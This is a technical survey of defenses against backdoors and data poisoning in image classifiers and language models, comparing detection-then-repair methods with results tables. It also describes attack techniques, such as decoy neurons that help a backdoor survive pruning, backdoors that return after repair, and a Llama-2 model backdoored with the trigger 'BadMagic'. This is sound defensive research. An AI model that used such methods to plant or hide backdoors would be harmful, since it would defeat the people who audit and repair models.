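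The table shows accuracy on triggered test images as a percentage of the accuracy a model reaches after retraining with all the poison removed. Except in the last column, the figures are averages over cases where the defender knew between 10% and 100% of the poison.

| Data and trigger | No defense | Retraining | Potion | Change in clean accuracy with Potion | Potion with one known sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
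| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, patch | 18.2% | 40.7% | 93.7% | −1.4 points | 68.0% |
| Imagenette, patch | 12.6% | 25.8% | 97.3% | −0.5 points | 72.2% |
| Imagenette, wave over the image | 14.3% | 26.2% | 80.8% | −2.1 points | 23.6% |
| Imagenette, patch in a random corner | 56.3% | 65.4% | 97.7% | −1.6 points | No effect |
| ImageNet-1K, patch | 11.0% | 39.8% | 70.8% | −0.4 points | 38.3% |

On the CIFAR datasets, SSD with Goel and colleagues' tuning reached 83.4% and lost 5.7 points of accuracy. Potion took 11 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 141 for retraining.

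Retraining's averages include cases where the defender knew all the poisoned samples, and retraining succeeds by definition in those cases. Its typical result with partial knowledge is therefore even worse than the table shows. These results are the clearest evidence that a repair stage can beat filter-and-retrain when both get the same flagged samples. Retraining did well in the HARVEY and Delta-Influence tests because the detectors had found nearly all the poisoned samples in the trigger attacks.

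The advantage shrinks with harder triggers. Schoepf and colleagues suggest that a wave pattern is harder to remove than a patch because it is more entangled with the image. The results are also unreliable with only one known sample, with the standard deviation on ImageNet-1K as large as the average.

Two later methods also work with partial knowledge. RELOAD, from Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, starts from the fact that gradients add up. The defender subtracts the gradient on the data being kept from the gradient on all the data, which leaves the gradient on the flagged samples:

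∇L(flagged) = ∇L(all data) − ∇L(kept data)

RELOAD takes one step that raises the loss on the flagged samples, resets the weights most closely tied to them, and then trains on the kept data until the model recovers. With 100 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, it restored high accuracy on triggered images even when the defender knew only ten of the poisoned ones.

This is surprising, because RELOAD's last step trains on data that still contains the other 90 poisoned images. By Schoepf and colleagues' reasoning, that should bring the trigger back. Perhaps 90 images are too few to restore it in a model that already classifies well. A test with 500 or 1,000 would be more convincing. On CIFAR-100, BadT did better than RELOAD but took much more computation. BadT did poorly in Goel and colleagues' tests, so its results evidently depend a lot on how researchers set it up.

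Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, go further and repair the model without its training data. Their method needs only a small set of samples with the same kind of corruption, which don't have to come from the original dataset. It uses task arithmetic, which treats what a model learns from a set of examples as a change in its weights that can be added or subtracted. They report that this nearly eliminates backdoor triggers with little damage to the model. A defender who has recognized the trigger could make such samples, so a detector that finds only a handful of poisoned images might still be useful.

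Most of these results assume that the known poisoned samples are a random selection of all the poisoned samples. A defender can get a random selection by inspecting random samples by hand, but an automatic detector tends to find the poisoned images that stand out most. If an attacker uses two triggers and the detector recognizes only one, the repair stage has no example of the other, however many images the detector finds. Schoepf and colleagues' single-sample test has a milder version of this problem when the patch moves between corners, and their method had no effect in that case.

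### Unlearning can fail even with all the poison known

Even perfect detection doesn't guarantee a successful repair. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) found in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* that practical unlearning methods failed to remove the effects of several types of poisoning, even with all the poisoned samples identified. They see some promise in unlearning as a way to avoid retraining, but conclude that for now it has limited benefit over retraining.

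Their results are easier to reconcile with Potion's than the title suggests. Potion succeeds against triggers, which make a small number of weights unusually important. Other kinds of poisoning may spread their effect over the whole model, as the swapped cat and dog labels did, leaving few such weights to find.

*MUBox* (2025), a framework for testing unlearning methods, also assumes that the defender has identified all the poison. Its results on CIFAR-10 varied considerably with the type of attack and its settings. One method, PGU, kept its accuracy when unlearning 2,500 mislabeled images but not when unlearning 5,000. If the defender knows all the poison, retraining without it solves the problem, so the only advantage of repair is that it saves time. The case for repair is stronger when detection is poor, provided the attack uses a trigger that the known samples reveal.

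### Clean samples flagged by mistake

In Goel and colleagues' experiments, every sample given to the repair methods was poisoned. They mention false alarms only as a complication for future work. Real detectors produce many false alarms, and the damage depends on what the defender does with the flagged samples.

The retraining results showed that discarding clean images does little harm unless the detector flags a large part of one class. Unlearning a clean photograph of a bird is much worse, because the model classifies it by the same features as other birds. Raising the loss on that image weakens those features, which also affects birds the detector didn't flag. False alarms also tend to cluster in the attacker's target class, so the unlearning step can repeatedly push the model away from that class.

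If *q* is the detector's precision, the average gradient over the flagged samples is

*g* = *q* · *g*_poison + (1 − *q*) · *g*_clean

where *g*_poison and *g*_clean are the average gradients on the poisoned and clean samples among them. Moving the weights along *g* raises the loss on both groups. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) states the condition for complete removal in similar terms: the unlearning task should align with the backdoor task and stay orthogonal to the clean one, so that changing the first leaves the second alone. Clean samples in the flagged set break this condition, since their gradient is part of the clean task. In Delta-Influence's tests, where precision was often below 20%, both SCRUB and SSD damaged the model.

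Gradient ascent also speeds up as it goes. The cross-entropy loss on a sample is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of its label, and the gradient with respect to that label's score has size 1 − *p*. Unlearning lowers *p*, so the steps get larger, whereas in ordinary training *p* rises toward one and the steps get smaller. If the model assigns 99% probability to the label of a clean bird image, the gradient starts at 0.01 and reaches 0.9 by the time that probability has dropped to 10%.

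In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested ABL on data without any poison. Unlearning clean samples at the official code's learning rate caused a large drop in accuracy, so they reduced the rate to 0.0001 for their tests. A lower rate protects the model from false alarms but also weakens the removal of real poison, and the defender doesn't know whether the flagged samples are mostly clean or mostly poisoned.

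Another safeguard is to stop unlearning when accuracy drops. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which defends models that summarize text, uses a tenth of the fine-tuning learning rate and at most 50 steps. Every ten steps, it checks summary quality on 500 clean examples and goes back to the previous version of the model if quality has fallen below 95% of the original. This limits the damage, but it doesn't test whether the backdoor is gone. If the detector raises many false alarms, the check could halt unlearning while the trigger still works.

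Potion's stopping rule has the opposite weakness. If half the flagged images are clean, a perfectly repaired model will still predict the given label for at least half of the flagged set. But the search continues until that share falls to 20% of its starting value, which requires the model to misclassify most of the clean images. Potion therefore seems to need a high-precision detector as much as ABL does, though Schoepf and colleagues didn't test this case.

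The detector's threshold should therefore depend on the repair method. A defender who plans to retrain should flag generously, since discarding a few thousand images usually does less harm than missing a hundred poisoned ones. For unlearning, the defender should flag only the most certain cases. In the earlier example with 50,000 images, 95% recall and 51% precision would be sensible for retraining against a smaller attack but bad for unlearning.

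### The same unlearning step with different detectors

Wang and colleagues' tests also show how much an unlearning step depends on the detector that supplies its samples. They studied all-to-X attacks, in which one trigger sends images to X target classes, depending on each image's true class. For example, the model might label a cat with the trigger patch as a truck, and a ship with the same patch as a deer. An ordinary attack with one target has X = 1.

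The tests covered ABL itself and two detectors that have no repair stage of their own. SCALE-UP increases an image's pixel values and checks whether the prediction stays the same, which is a sign of a trigger. IBD makes the same check after increasing some of the model's internal parameters. Each detector flagged 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data, or 500 images, and ABL's unlearning step then used those images to try to remove the backdoor.

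Against ordinary attacks with 5% of the data poisoned, all of these combinations reduced the ASR from 97.4% to about 12% or less. Against several targets, they often failed. These are the average ASRs over five runs, with the ways of assigning target classes that earlier attacks used:

| Poisoned images | Target classes | ABL | IBD with ABL's unlearning | SCALE-UP with ABL's unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
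| 100 | 2 | 3.6% | 26.0% | 68.3% |
| 100 | 10 | 2.3% | 35.0% | 37.9% |
| 300 | 2 | 68.5% | 17.1% | 70.6% |
| 300 | 10 | 44.1% | 63.9% | 57.4% |

With 300 poisoned images and two targets, switching the detector from SCALE-UP to IBD lowered the attack success rate from 70.6% to 17.1%, with the same number of flagged images and the same unlearning step. With ten targets, neither detector helped much. At 100 poisoned images, the attack succeeded only 43.8% of the time without a defense, so the 35.0% and 37.9% in the table are little improvement.

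This happens because the detectors rely on the backdoor being an unusually simple rule. An all-to-X backdoor is not simple, since the model has to recognize a cat before it can label it a truck. Poisoned images are therefore no longer unusually stable under IBD's test. With ten targets, their loss early in training is even higher than that of clean images, so ABL should isolate mostly clean ones.

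That makes it hard to attribute ABL's low ASR with 100 poisoned images to good detection. ABL changes the training from the first epoch, so its modified loss may have kept the model from learning such a rare and complicated rule. The comparison between IBD and SCALE-UP is therefore the better test of swapping detectors. The comparison also leaves out clean accuracy after the defense. With only 100 poisoned images, at least 400 of the 500 flagged ones must have been clean, and unlearning them probably did some damage.

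A defense can catch some of the detector's errors by testing whether each repair worked. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes a defense whose detector proposes candidate target classes. For each candidate in turn, the defender reconstructs a trigger, stamps it on trusted clean images that keep their true labels, and uses these images to train a small add-on to the model. Repairing for the wrong class leaves the attack success rate unchanged, so the defender keeps the repair that sharply lowers it. This helps only if the true target is among the candidates.

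### Do two layers multiply the protection?

It is tempting to argue that two imperfect defenses make one very good one. If the detector fails against 10% of attacks and the repair stage also fails against 10%, only 1% should get past both. The general formula is

P(both fail) = P(detector fails) × P(repair fails | detector fails)

and the answer is 1% only if the last term is also 10%. In other words, the repair stage must work just as well on the attacks that beat the detector as on all the others.

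A repair stage that unlearns the flagged samples can't correct the detector's mistakes. If the detector flags the wrong samples, the repair stage unlearns the wrong samples and almost always fails. It will also fail against some attacks that the detector handled well. Suppose that, out of 100 attacks, ten beat the detector and the repair fails against nine of the other 90. Detection followed by repair then fails against 19% of attacks, nearly double the rate of about 10% for filtering and retraining with the same detector.

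Methods such as Potion make repair more likely to work, because finding 10% of the poison is enough for them but not for retraining. How much this helps depends on how detectors fail. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the detector CT missed all the poison under two of the twelve attacks, so no repair that relies on flagged samples could have worked in those cases. PSBD found only 2.6% of the poisoned samples under the SIG attack. That might be enough for a method like Potion, but SIG uses a wave pattern, and Potion removed a wave pattern less completely than a patch.

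The argument also fails if "10%" refers to poisoned images instead of attacks. The few hundred images a filter misses can be enough to create a complete backdoor, so multiplying the share of missed images by a repair method's ASR gives a meaningless number.

A repair that doesn't use the detector's output comes much closer to being a real second layer of defense. For example, the defender could filter the data, retrain, and then apply FT-SAM with trusted clean images. Even if the detector misses every poisoned sample, FT-SAM can still remove the backdoor, because it doesn't need to know which samples were poisoned. However, the defender needs trusted images, and the model usually loses a little accuracy, even when filtering alone was enough to prevent the backdoor.

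Detection and repair are unlikely to fail independently, even when the repair doesn't use the flagged samples, because an attack that is hard to detect may be hard to repair for the same reason. Wang and colleagues tested Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse, neither of which uses flagged samples. With 300 poisoned images and ten targets, the attack success rate was still 44.6% after Fine-Pruning and 68.1% after Neural Cleanse.

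Neural Cleanse searches for a class that an unusually small pattern can trigger. When a backdoor has many target classes, none stands out, so Neural Cleanse treats the model as clean. Fine-Pruning looks for neurons that serve only the backdoor, but this backdoor shares many neurons with ordinary recognition. Like the detectors, both methods were built for a simple shortcut to a single class. If half of the attacks that get past a detector also get past the repair, two layers with 10% failure rates would let through 5% of attacks. This is better than one layer's 10% but worse than the 1% expected if the failures were independent. The true figure depends on the attacks, so it can't be calculated from the two failure rates alone.

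### When one defense undoes another

Two defenses can also interfere with each other. According to *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024), this happens when the later defense removes something the earlier one relies on or overrides the earlier one's changes. For instance, some companies plant a harmless backdoor in a model as a watermark to prove ownership. Adversarial training, which makes a model resist small malicious changes to its inputs, tends to remove that watermark.

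Duddu and colleagues turned this into a short checklist and compared it with a simpler rule, that two defenses work together if they act at different stages of training and use. For eight combinations from earlier studies, the checklist predicted seven outcomes correctly and the simpler rule predicted four. Balanced accuracy, which gives successful and unsuccessful combinations equal weight, was 90% for the checklist and 40% for the rule. On 30 combinations that the researchers tested themselves, it was 86% and 36%. Nearly all of these combinations pair defenses against different risks, such as theft and unfairness. Duddu and colleagues left out training-data filtering and pairs of defenses with the same goal, so they didn't test detection followed by repair of the same backdoor.

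Their two causes still apply to such a chain. Detectors like those in ABL and HARVEY need a model that has learned the trigger. A defender who repairs the model first and then uses it to search the data has removed the signal that the detector looks for. Detection should therefore come first, and the list of flagged samples remains valid however much the model changes afterward. (The search with a repaired model, described earlier, is different because it compares the model's answers with the labels.)

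Missed poison can override the repair whenever training continues on data that still contains it. SCRUB alternates between raising the loss on the flagged samples and training on the rest. Schoepf and colleagues argue that the second step can restore the trigger that the first step has weakened. The same could happen if a developer repairs a model successfully and then, months later, updates it with the old dataset.

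## Can the second stage win back accuracy that the first stage lost?

A second stage can usually restore most of the accuracy a model loses when a defender prunes or resets its weights. If the defender has only discarded data, there is rarely much accuracy to restore. Results after each stage are available for two recent methods, whose first stages lowered accuracy by an average of 10 and 31 points. Their second stages regained about 86% of that loss but also brought back a little of the backdoor.

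Neither method searches for poisoned samples, and neither does fine-pruning, the older method they build on. So their results show that a damaged model can recover, but not that detection helps.

### Discarded data and damaged weights

A defender who filters the data and retrains loses whatever the new model would have learned from the wrongly flagged images. On CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points with HARVEY's filter and about 1.2 with Delta-Influence, which flags many more clean images. To reduce this loss, the defender can check the flagged images again and return the clean ones, as HARVEY does with meta-splitting, or keep the flagged images without their labels, as DBD does. Training longer on the images that passed the filter helps a model that had not finished learning, but it can't replace the information in the removed images.

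Pruning and unlearning damage the model's weights. This can reduce accuracy much more than leaving samples out of training, but the loss is easier to reverse because most of the network is intact and training on clean images can restore the rest. A two-stage defense that unlearns some samples and never trains on others can lose accuracy in both ways, and further training on clean data mainly repairs the damage to the weights.

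### Fine-pruning and the attacker who expects it

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) argued in *Fine-Pruning* that neither pruning nor fine-tuning is enough by itself. They assumed a defender who outsourced the training, received a backdoored model, and has some clean data.

To prune the model, the defender runs clean inputs through it and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. The defender then removes neurons one by one, starting with the least active, and stops when clean accuracy has dropped by about four points. This reduced the ASR from 99% to 0% for a face recognizer with a sunglasses trigger, from 77% to 13% for a spoken-digit recognizer with a noise trigger, and from 98% to 35% for a traffic-sign model with a Post-it note trigger. The ASR dropped sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were removed.

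An attacker who expects this can prepare for it in four steps:

1. Train the model on clean data.
2. Prune the neurons that clean inputs leave dormant.
3. Retrain the smaller network on poisoned data, so that the backdoor and the normal task have to share neurons.
4. Put the pruned neurons back as decoys, with lower biases so that they stay dormant.

The defender then prunes the decoys first, which leaves the backdoor intact. On the face recognizer, the backdoor kept working until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. On speech, getting the attack success rate down to 13% reduced accuracy by 55%.

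Fine-tuning has the opposite weakness. Gradient descent changes a neuron's weights only if some input activates the neuron. The neurons behind an ordinary backdoor stay silent on clean inputs, so fine-tuning leaves them alone. If the attacker has moved the backdoor into active neurons to escape pruning, fine-tuning can reach it. Liu and colleagues therefore prune first and fine-tune afterward, which should leave the attacker nowhere to put the backdoor:

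| Task and attacker | ASR, no defense | ASR, fine-tuning | ASR, fine-pruning | Clean accuracy before and after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.8%, 97.8% |
| Speech, ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% | 99.0%, 98.8% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9%, 87.3% |
| Faces, expects pruning | 99.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.4%, 97.7% |
| Speech, expects pruning | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0.0% | 98.8%, 98.6% |
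| Traffic signs, expects pruning | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% | 82.0%, 87.4% |

(On traffic signs any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker, which partly explains the high figures.)

Fine-tuning restored nearly all the accuracy that pruning had removed, leaving it at most 0.2 points below where it started. The model in the last row gained 5.4 points because it had needed more training; fine-tuning it without pruning raised accuracy by 5.2 points.

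Liu and colleagues write that fine-tuning alone works as well as fine-pruning against an attacker who expects pruning. On speech, however, fine-tuning alone left an attack success rate of 52%, compared with 0% for fine-pruning. This doesn't quite fit the theory that the decoy neurons play no part in the backdoor, since removing them should then not matter that much.

Both steps of fine-pruning act on the model. The defender never separates poisoned training samples from clean ones and may not have the poisoned ones at all. The paper is good evidence for following pruning with recovery training, but not for detection followed by repair, which it did not test.

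Newer attacks also cast doubt on the idea that fine-tuning overwrites a backdoor in active neurons. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) builds a backdoor into a vision transformer as a kind of logic gate. Pruning lowered clean accuracy from 78.9% to 74.4%, and fine-tuning raised it to 79.6%, slightly above the starting point. The ASR was still above 92%, so the recovery in clean accuracy did not mean the backdoor was gone.

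A backdoor may survive pruning even if the attacker did not plan for it. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tested clean-label attacks on spiking networks, which process signals as pulses over time. Pruning the networks until they lost four points of accuracy removed none of the backdoors. The paper's explanation is that the model learns a clean-label trigger with neurons it already uses for normal inputs.

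### TSBD: resetting suspect weights

The Two-Stage Backdoor Defense (TSBD), from Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, uses a better guide to the backdoor than low activity. The defender needs the backdoored model and clean images equal to 5% of the training set, which is 2,500 for CIFAR-10. The first three steps below make up the first stage:

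1. The defender makes a copy of the model and raises its loss on the clean images until it gets only 10% of them right.
2. The defender measures how much each neuron changed. For neuron *k*, the neuron weight change is NWC_*k* = Σ_*i* | *θ*ᵢ(unlearned) − *θ*ᵢ(original) |, summed over the neuron's weights.
3. In the original model, the defender takes the 15% of neurons that changed most and sets 70% of their weights to zero, again choosing those that changed most.
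4. The defender fine-tunes the model on the clean images for 20 epochs, with a penalty on large gradients.

Surprisingly, unlearning *clean* images reveals the backdoor. Lin and colleagues found that the neurons that change most when the model unlearns clean images also tend to change most when it unlearns poisoned ones. Their explanation is that clean unlearning makes the neurons that respond to the trigger respond more strongly, which drowns out the signals needed for ordinary images. The link between the two kinds of unlearning is an observed correlation, so an attack could break it.

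The penalty in the last step comes from a second observation, that neurons in a backdoored model have larger gradients during unlearning than those in a clean one. The loss is

L = L_CE + λ ‖ ∇L_CE ‖

where L_CE is the usual cross-entropy loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing this exactly would require second derivatives. The defender instead calculates the gradient twice, at the current weights and at weights shifted a small distance uphill, and takes a weighted average, with 70% of the weight on the second.

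Lin and colleagues report clean accuracy and ASR after each stage for four attacks on CIFAR-10. LF uses a smooth, low-frequency pattern as its trigger, and SSBA uses a different faint pattern for each image:

| Attack | No defense | Weights reset | Then plain fine-tuning | Then fine-tuning with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.3% / 95.0% | 80.9% / 0.0% | 90.7% / 1.7% | 90.7% / 1.4% |
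| Blended | 93.5% / 99.9% | 82.7% / 0.0% | 91.4% / 6.4% | 91.6% / 2.6% |
| LF | 93.2% / 99.3% | 82.4% / 0.0% | 91.5% / 5.6% | 91.2% / 2.6% |
| SSBA | 92.9% / 97.9% | 83.1% / 0.0% | 91.1% / 7.6% | 91.6% / 1.7% |
| Average | 92.7% / 98.0% | 82.3% / 0.0% | 91.2% / 5.3% | 91.3% / 2.1% |

Resetting the weights removed the backdoor but lowered accuracy by about ten points. Fine-tuning regained nine of those points with or without the penalty, but the penalty reduced the average attack success rate from 5.3% to 2.1%.

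Part of the rise from zero is probably ordinary misclassification, which at 91% accuracy should put about 1% of triggered images in the attacker's class. That would account for most of the 1.4% and 1.7% but not the 7.6% that plain fine-tuning left with SSBA. The reset models put no triggered images in that class even though they made twice as many errors, so resetting the weights may have made them less likely to predict it.

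How the defender chooses the weights also affects how much accuracy the second stage has to recover. Lin and colleagues compared three versions just after each had eliminated the backdoor. Setting every weight in the chosen neurons to zero left an average accuracy of 74.2%, eight points lower than resetting only the most changed weights in those neurons.

Across eight attacks, TSBD's average ASR was 2.2%, compared with 54.7% for fine-pruning with the same clean images. TSBD's average accuracy was slightly higher than that of the undefended models, though *TARE* found that TSBD can also raise accuracy on a model that was never poisoned.

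### Fusing the pruned model with the backdoored one

*Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a pruned model can recover lost accuracy without any training data. Its method, optimal transport-based backdoor repairing (OTBR), takes the missing abilities from the backdoored model, which still has everything that pruning removed, including the high clean accuracy.

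The first stage resembles TSBD's, but the defender has no clean images, so it raises the loss on random noise with random labels instead. The defender then prunes the neurons that changed most.

The simplest second stage would be to average the weights of the two models. But the pruned neurons are zero in one model and intact in the other, so averaging restores the backdoor at reduced strength. OTBR first fills the gaps with material from the surviving neurons. For each layer, it looks for a transport plan *T* that solves

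minimize Σ_*ij* *T*ᵢⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ, subject to Σ_*j* *T*ᵢⱼ = 1/*n* and Σ_*i* *T*ᵢⱼ = *β*ⱼ

Here *C*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the weights of neuron *i* in the pruned model and neuron *j* in the backdoored one. Each of the pruned model's *n* neurons supplies the same amount, and each position *j* receives an amount *β*ⱼ proportional to its weight change in the first stage. The most suspect positions therefore receive the most. Each position ends up with a blend of the pruned model's neurons, chosen to be as close as possible to what was there before. Only then does the defender average the two models:

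*θ*_final = λ *θ*_transported + (1 − λ) *θ*_backdoored

A higher λ removes more of the backdoor but also lowers accuracy more. In a test on BadNets, values between 0.4 and 0.8 worked.

These results are for the same four attacks, and the undefended models have the same accuracy and ASR as in the TSBD experiment. Each cell again gives clean accuracy, then ASR:

| Attack | Pruned | Then plain averaging | Then OTBR's fusion |
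|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 85.0% / 1.6% | 91.3% / 81.1% | 90.1% / 1.1% |
| Blended | 69.1% / 4.7% | 92.1% / 16.8% | 92.0% / 1.6% |
| LF | 54.2% / 0.8% | 91.0% / 60.4% | 87.7% / 9.7% |
| SSBA | 40.6% / 0.0% | 89.8% / 40.6% | 85.3% / 9.5% |
| Average | 62.2% / 1.8% | 91.0% / 49.7% | 88.8% / 5.5% |

Against SSBA, OTBR's pruning stage removed 52 points of accuracy and its fusion stage restored almost 45. The number of points regained is a poor measure of a defense, because it grows with the damage done by the first stage. TSBD regained only nine points on average and still ended with higher accuracy and a lower attack success rate than OTBR.

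Still, OTBR did this without using any images. It met the paper's standard for success (an ASR below 20% and an accuracy loss under ten points) in all 16 combinations of attack and dataset tested. That standard is lenient. Three of the four results with an ASR above 8% came from attacks with warped or image-specific triggers.

### How the backdoor comes back

The plain-averaging column shows the most extreme case of recovery restoring a backdoor, but ordinary training can do it too. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) reports that malware classifiers often converge back to the backdoored function even when the defender fine-tunes them only on clean data. Plain fine-tuning left an ASR of 82% in one of the paper's eight main settings and over 99% in the other seven.

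*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) describes the starting model as trapped in a "backdoor region", where the loss is low on both clean and triggered inputs. Training on clean images therefore does little to move the model out. The paper's experiments used all the available clean samples, so a shortage of data can't explain this. Resetting weights moves the model out of the region, but the easiest way for later training to regain accuracy may be to move it partway back.

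To prevent this, PBP first adds random noise to the weights, as Liu and colleagues suggested in 2018, and then fine-tunes the model while periodically reversing the updates to the most suspect weights. This reduced the ASR to 15–18% on Windows malware and 1–13% on Android malware, but lowered accuracy by about two points.

The defender can also make sure that pruned parts stay pruned. If the defender only sets a channel's weights to zero, the next training step can change them. The later layers still respond to that channel's signal as they did before, so if it becomes active again, it may again push the model toward the attacker's class. Many networks also add a learned offset after each convolution, so a channel with zeroed weights can still send a constant signal.

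The original fine-pruning avoids the problem by removing the channel from the network. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) gets the same effect in its version of fine-pruning by setting the channel's weights and biases to zero and multiplying its output by a fixed gate of zero. TARE's version also silences pruned channels at the layer's output. Pruning 30% or 40% of the channels and then fine-tuning brought the ASR below 5% in all 14 independently trained models with a patch backdoor. Pruning 20% did so in only ten, so silencing channels helps only if the defender has found enough of the channels that the backdoor uses.

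TSBD instead lets the reset weights train again. Otherwise, it would have to regain its accuracy with fewer working weights. The gradient penalty replaces the gate, and the results suggest it is a reasonable substitute, although the ASR doesn't quite return to zero.

A repaired model may also relearn the backdoor later. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, trained repaired models for five epochs on 1,000 images, a few of them poisoned. The ASR was then high again for every existing practical repair method they tested, but stayed low for models that had never been poisoned. Their own method, Path-Aware Minimization, kept the ASR low by moving the repaired model further from the backdoored one. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that 50 poisoned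 samples were enough to bring the backdoor back after fine-pruning on LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images.

### What a detector could add to recovery

Recovery depends heavily on how much clean data the defender has. In TARE's tests on never-poisoned models, fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 3.8 points with 1% of the training data and by 0.3 points with all of it. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) explains that the model overfits to a small set because the set doesn't cover the whole training distribution. A detector could help, since the samples it passes as clean usually far outnumber any trusted set.

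But those samples may include missed poison, and Min and colleagues' results suggest that a repaired model may need very little of it to relearn the backdoor. Their retraining sets contained less than 1% of the original poisoned samples, which at a 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 means fewer than 50 images. (They made up a larger share of the training data there than missed poison would in most chains, so the comparison is a bit pessimistic.)

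One precaution is to remove the backdoor again after recovery. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) studied this in a setting where many parties train a model together and the attackers keep contributing during recovery. Recovery training raised both accuracy and the ASR. Adjusting extreme weights as a last step brought the ASR back down. On handwritten digits, the full procedure ended with 96.9% accuracy and an ASR of 4.7%, compared with 94.4% and 8.4% without recovery training.

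The flagged samples may be even more useful than the presumed clean ones. Min and colleagues also found that fine-tuning the model on triggered images with their correct labels produced a repair that withstood retraining. They consider this impractical because the defender has to know the trigger, but a two-stage defense already has images containing it among the flagged samples. If someone relabels a few dozen of them, the model can learn directly to classify a truck with a trigger patch as a truck.

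*Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning* (2024) similarly fine-tunes the model after pruning, using all the available clean and backdoored samples, partly to target parts of the backdoor in unpruned layers. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) found a comparable effect in a language model that an attacker had prepared for pruning. With the pruned weights frozen, fine-tuning on general text made the model more useful but left the attack working. Adding security examples brought the ASR close to zero within five training steps, with about the same gain in usefulness.

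Relabeling would also make false alarms much less harmful than they are in unlearning. If the detector flags a clean bird image by mistake, the image keeps its label "bird", and training on it again does not harm the model.

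## Does the chain work for language models?

Detection followed by repair can remove backdoors from language models, at least from small ones that classify text. The clearest example is *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025), which left an attack success rate between 0% and 6% in 16 tests. But those tests don't show how much the detector contributed, and none involved open-ended answers.

Most of the recent defenses below for models that write text either stop after one step or assume somebody has already found the trigger. Filtering the data before fine-tuning worked very well against attacks that always add the same sentence. Repair worked well when the defender knew the trigger or had found a good substitute for it. Further training on clean data alone is less reliable and may help hide a backdoor.

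### What changes when the data is text

A text trigger can be a rare word, a fixed sentence, a writing style or a sentence structure. A style or structure leaves no odd word for a detector to find. Parts of a trigger can also activate the backdoor. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, trained Llama-2-7B to answer harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic". The model answered 70% of test requests with the full word, 36% with only "Magic" and 32% with only "gic".

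Language models also differ from classifiers in their outputs. A classifier has a short list of labels, so a defender can test each one as the attacker's target. A chat model has no such list, and a backdoor might make it insult the user, refuse a request or insert malicious code into a program. A good answer can also take many forms, so there is often no single correct answer to compare an output with.

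Filtering and retraining is still realistic if the poison is in the fine-tuning data, because the defender only has to repeat the fine-tuning. If the poison is in the pretraining data, starting again may be far too expensive. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which about 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean data surrounded them. A filter would have to find nearly all of those documents in an enormous collection. A user who has only the finished model can't filter the training data.

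### DUP: unlearning the inputs that look wrong

DUP is for a defender who has downloaded a backdoored model and has a few hundred trusted clean texts. Its detector checks the inputs the deployed model receives, whereas most chains search the training data. The defender therefore doesn't need the training data but has to wait until somebody uses the trigger.

The detector gives each text *x* an anomaly score with two parts. The first is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the text lies from ordinary texts inside the model:

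Mᵢ(*x*) = √[ ( *f*ᵢ(*x*) − *c*ᵢ )ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ ( *f*ᵢ(*x*) − *c*ᵢ ) ]

Here *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the list of numbers that layer *i* uses to represent the text, and *c*ᵢ and Σᵢ are the average and covariance of these lists over trusted texts. The distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where trusted texts vary little. The defender averages this distance over the three layers that best separate the classes.

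The other part looks at how the representation changes from layer to layer. The defender subtracts each layer's numbers from the next layer's, stacks the differences in a matrix, and calculates its singular values *s*₁ ≥ *s*₂ ≥ …, which measure how strongly the changes run in each independent direction. The score is

S_SS(*x*) = *s*₁ / Σⱼ *s*ⱼ

The score is 1 if all the changes run along one line. Hu and colleagues expect a trigger to push the representation in one dominant direction.

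The defender puts both parts on a common scale and adds them, with 90% of the weight on the distance. The threshold is the score that 5% of the trusted validation texts exceed. The layer-to-layer part made little difference in most tests, but with a rare-word trigger in the model BART, it raised the chance that a poisoned text outscores a clean one from 85.7% to 99.3%.

For the repair stage, the defender copies the model, freezes the copy's weights, and adds low-rank adapters (LoRA), small trainable matrices that adjust the frozen weights. Only the adapters change in training. The original model serves as a "teacher" that the copy, the "student", learns to contradict on flagged texts:

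L = −λ_asr · KL( student(*x′*) ‖ teacher(*x′*) ) + λ_acc · CE( student(*x*), *y* )

KL measures how much the two models' predicted probabilities differ on a flagged text *x′*. CE is the standard cross-entropy loss on a presumed clean text *x* with its true label *y*. Texts sent to a deployed model have no true labels, so a real defender would have to label some of them or use the trusted texts instead.

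### What DUP achieved on movie reviews

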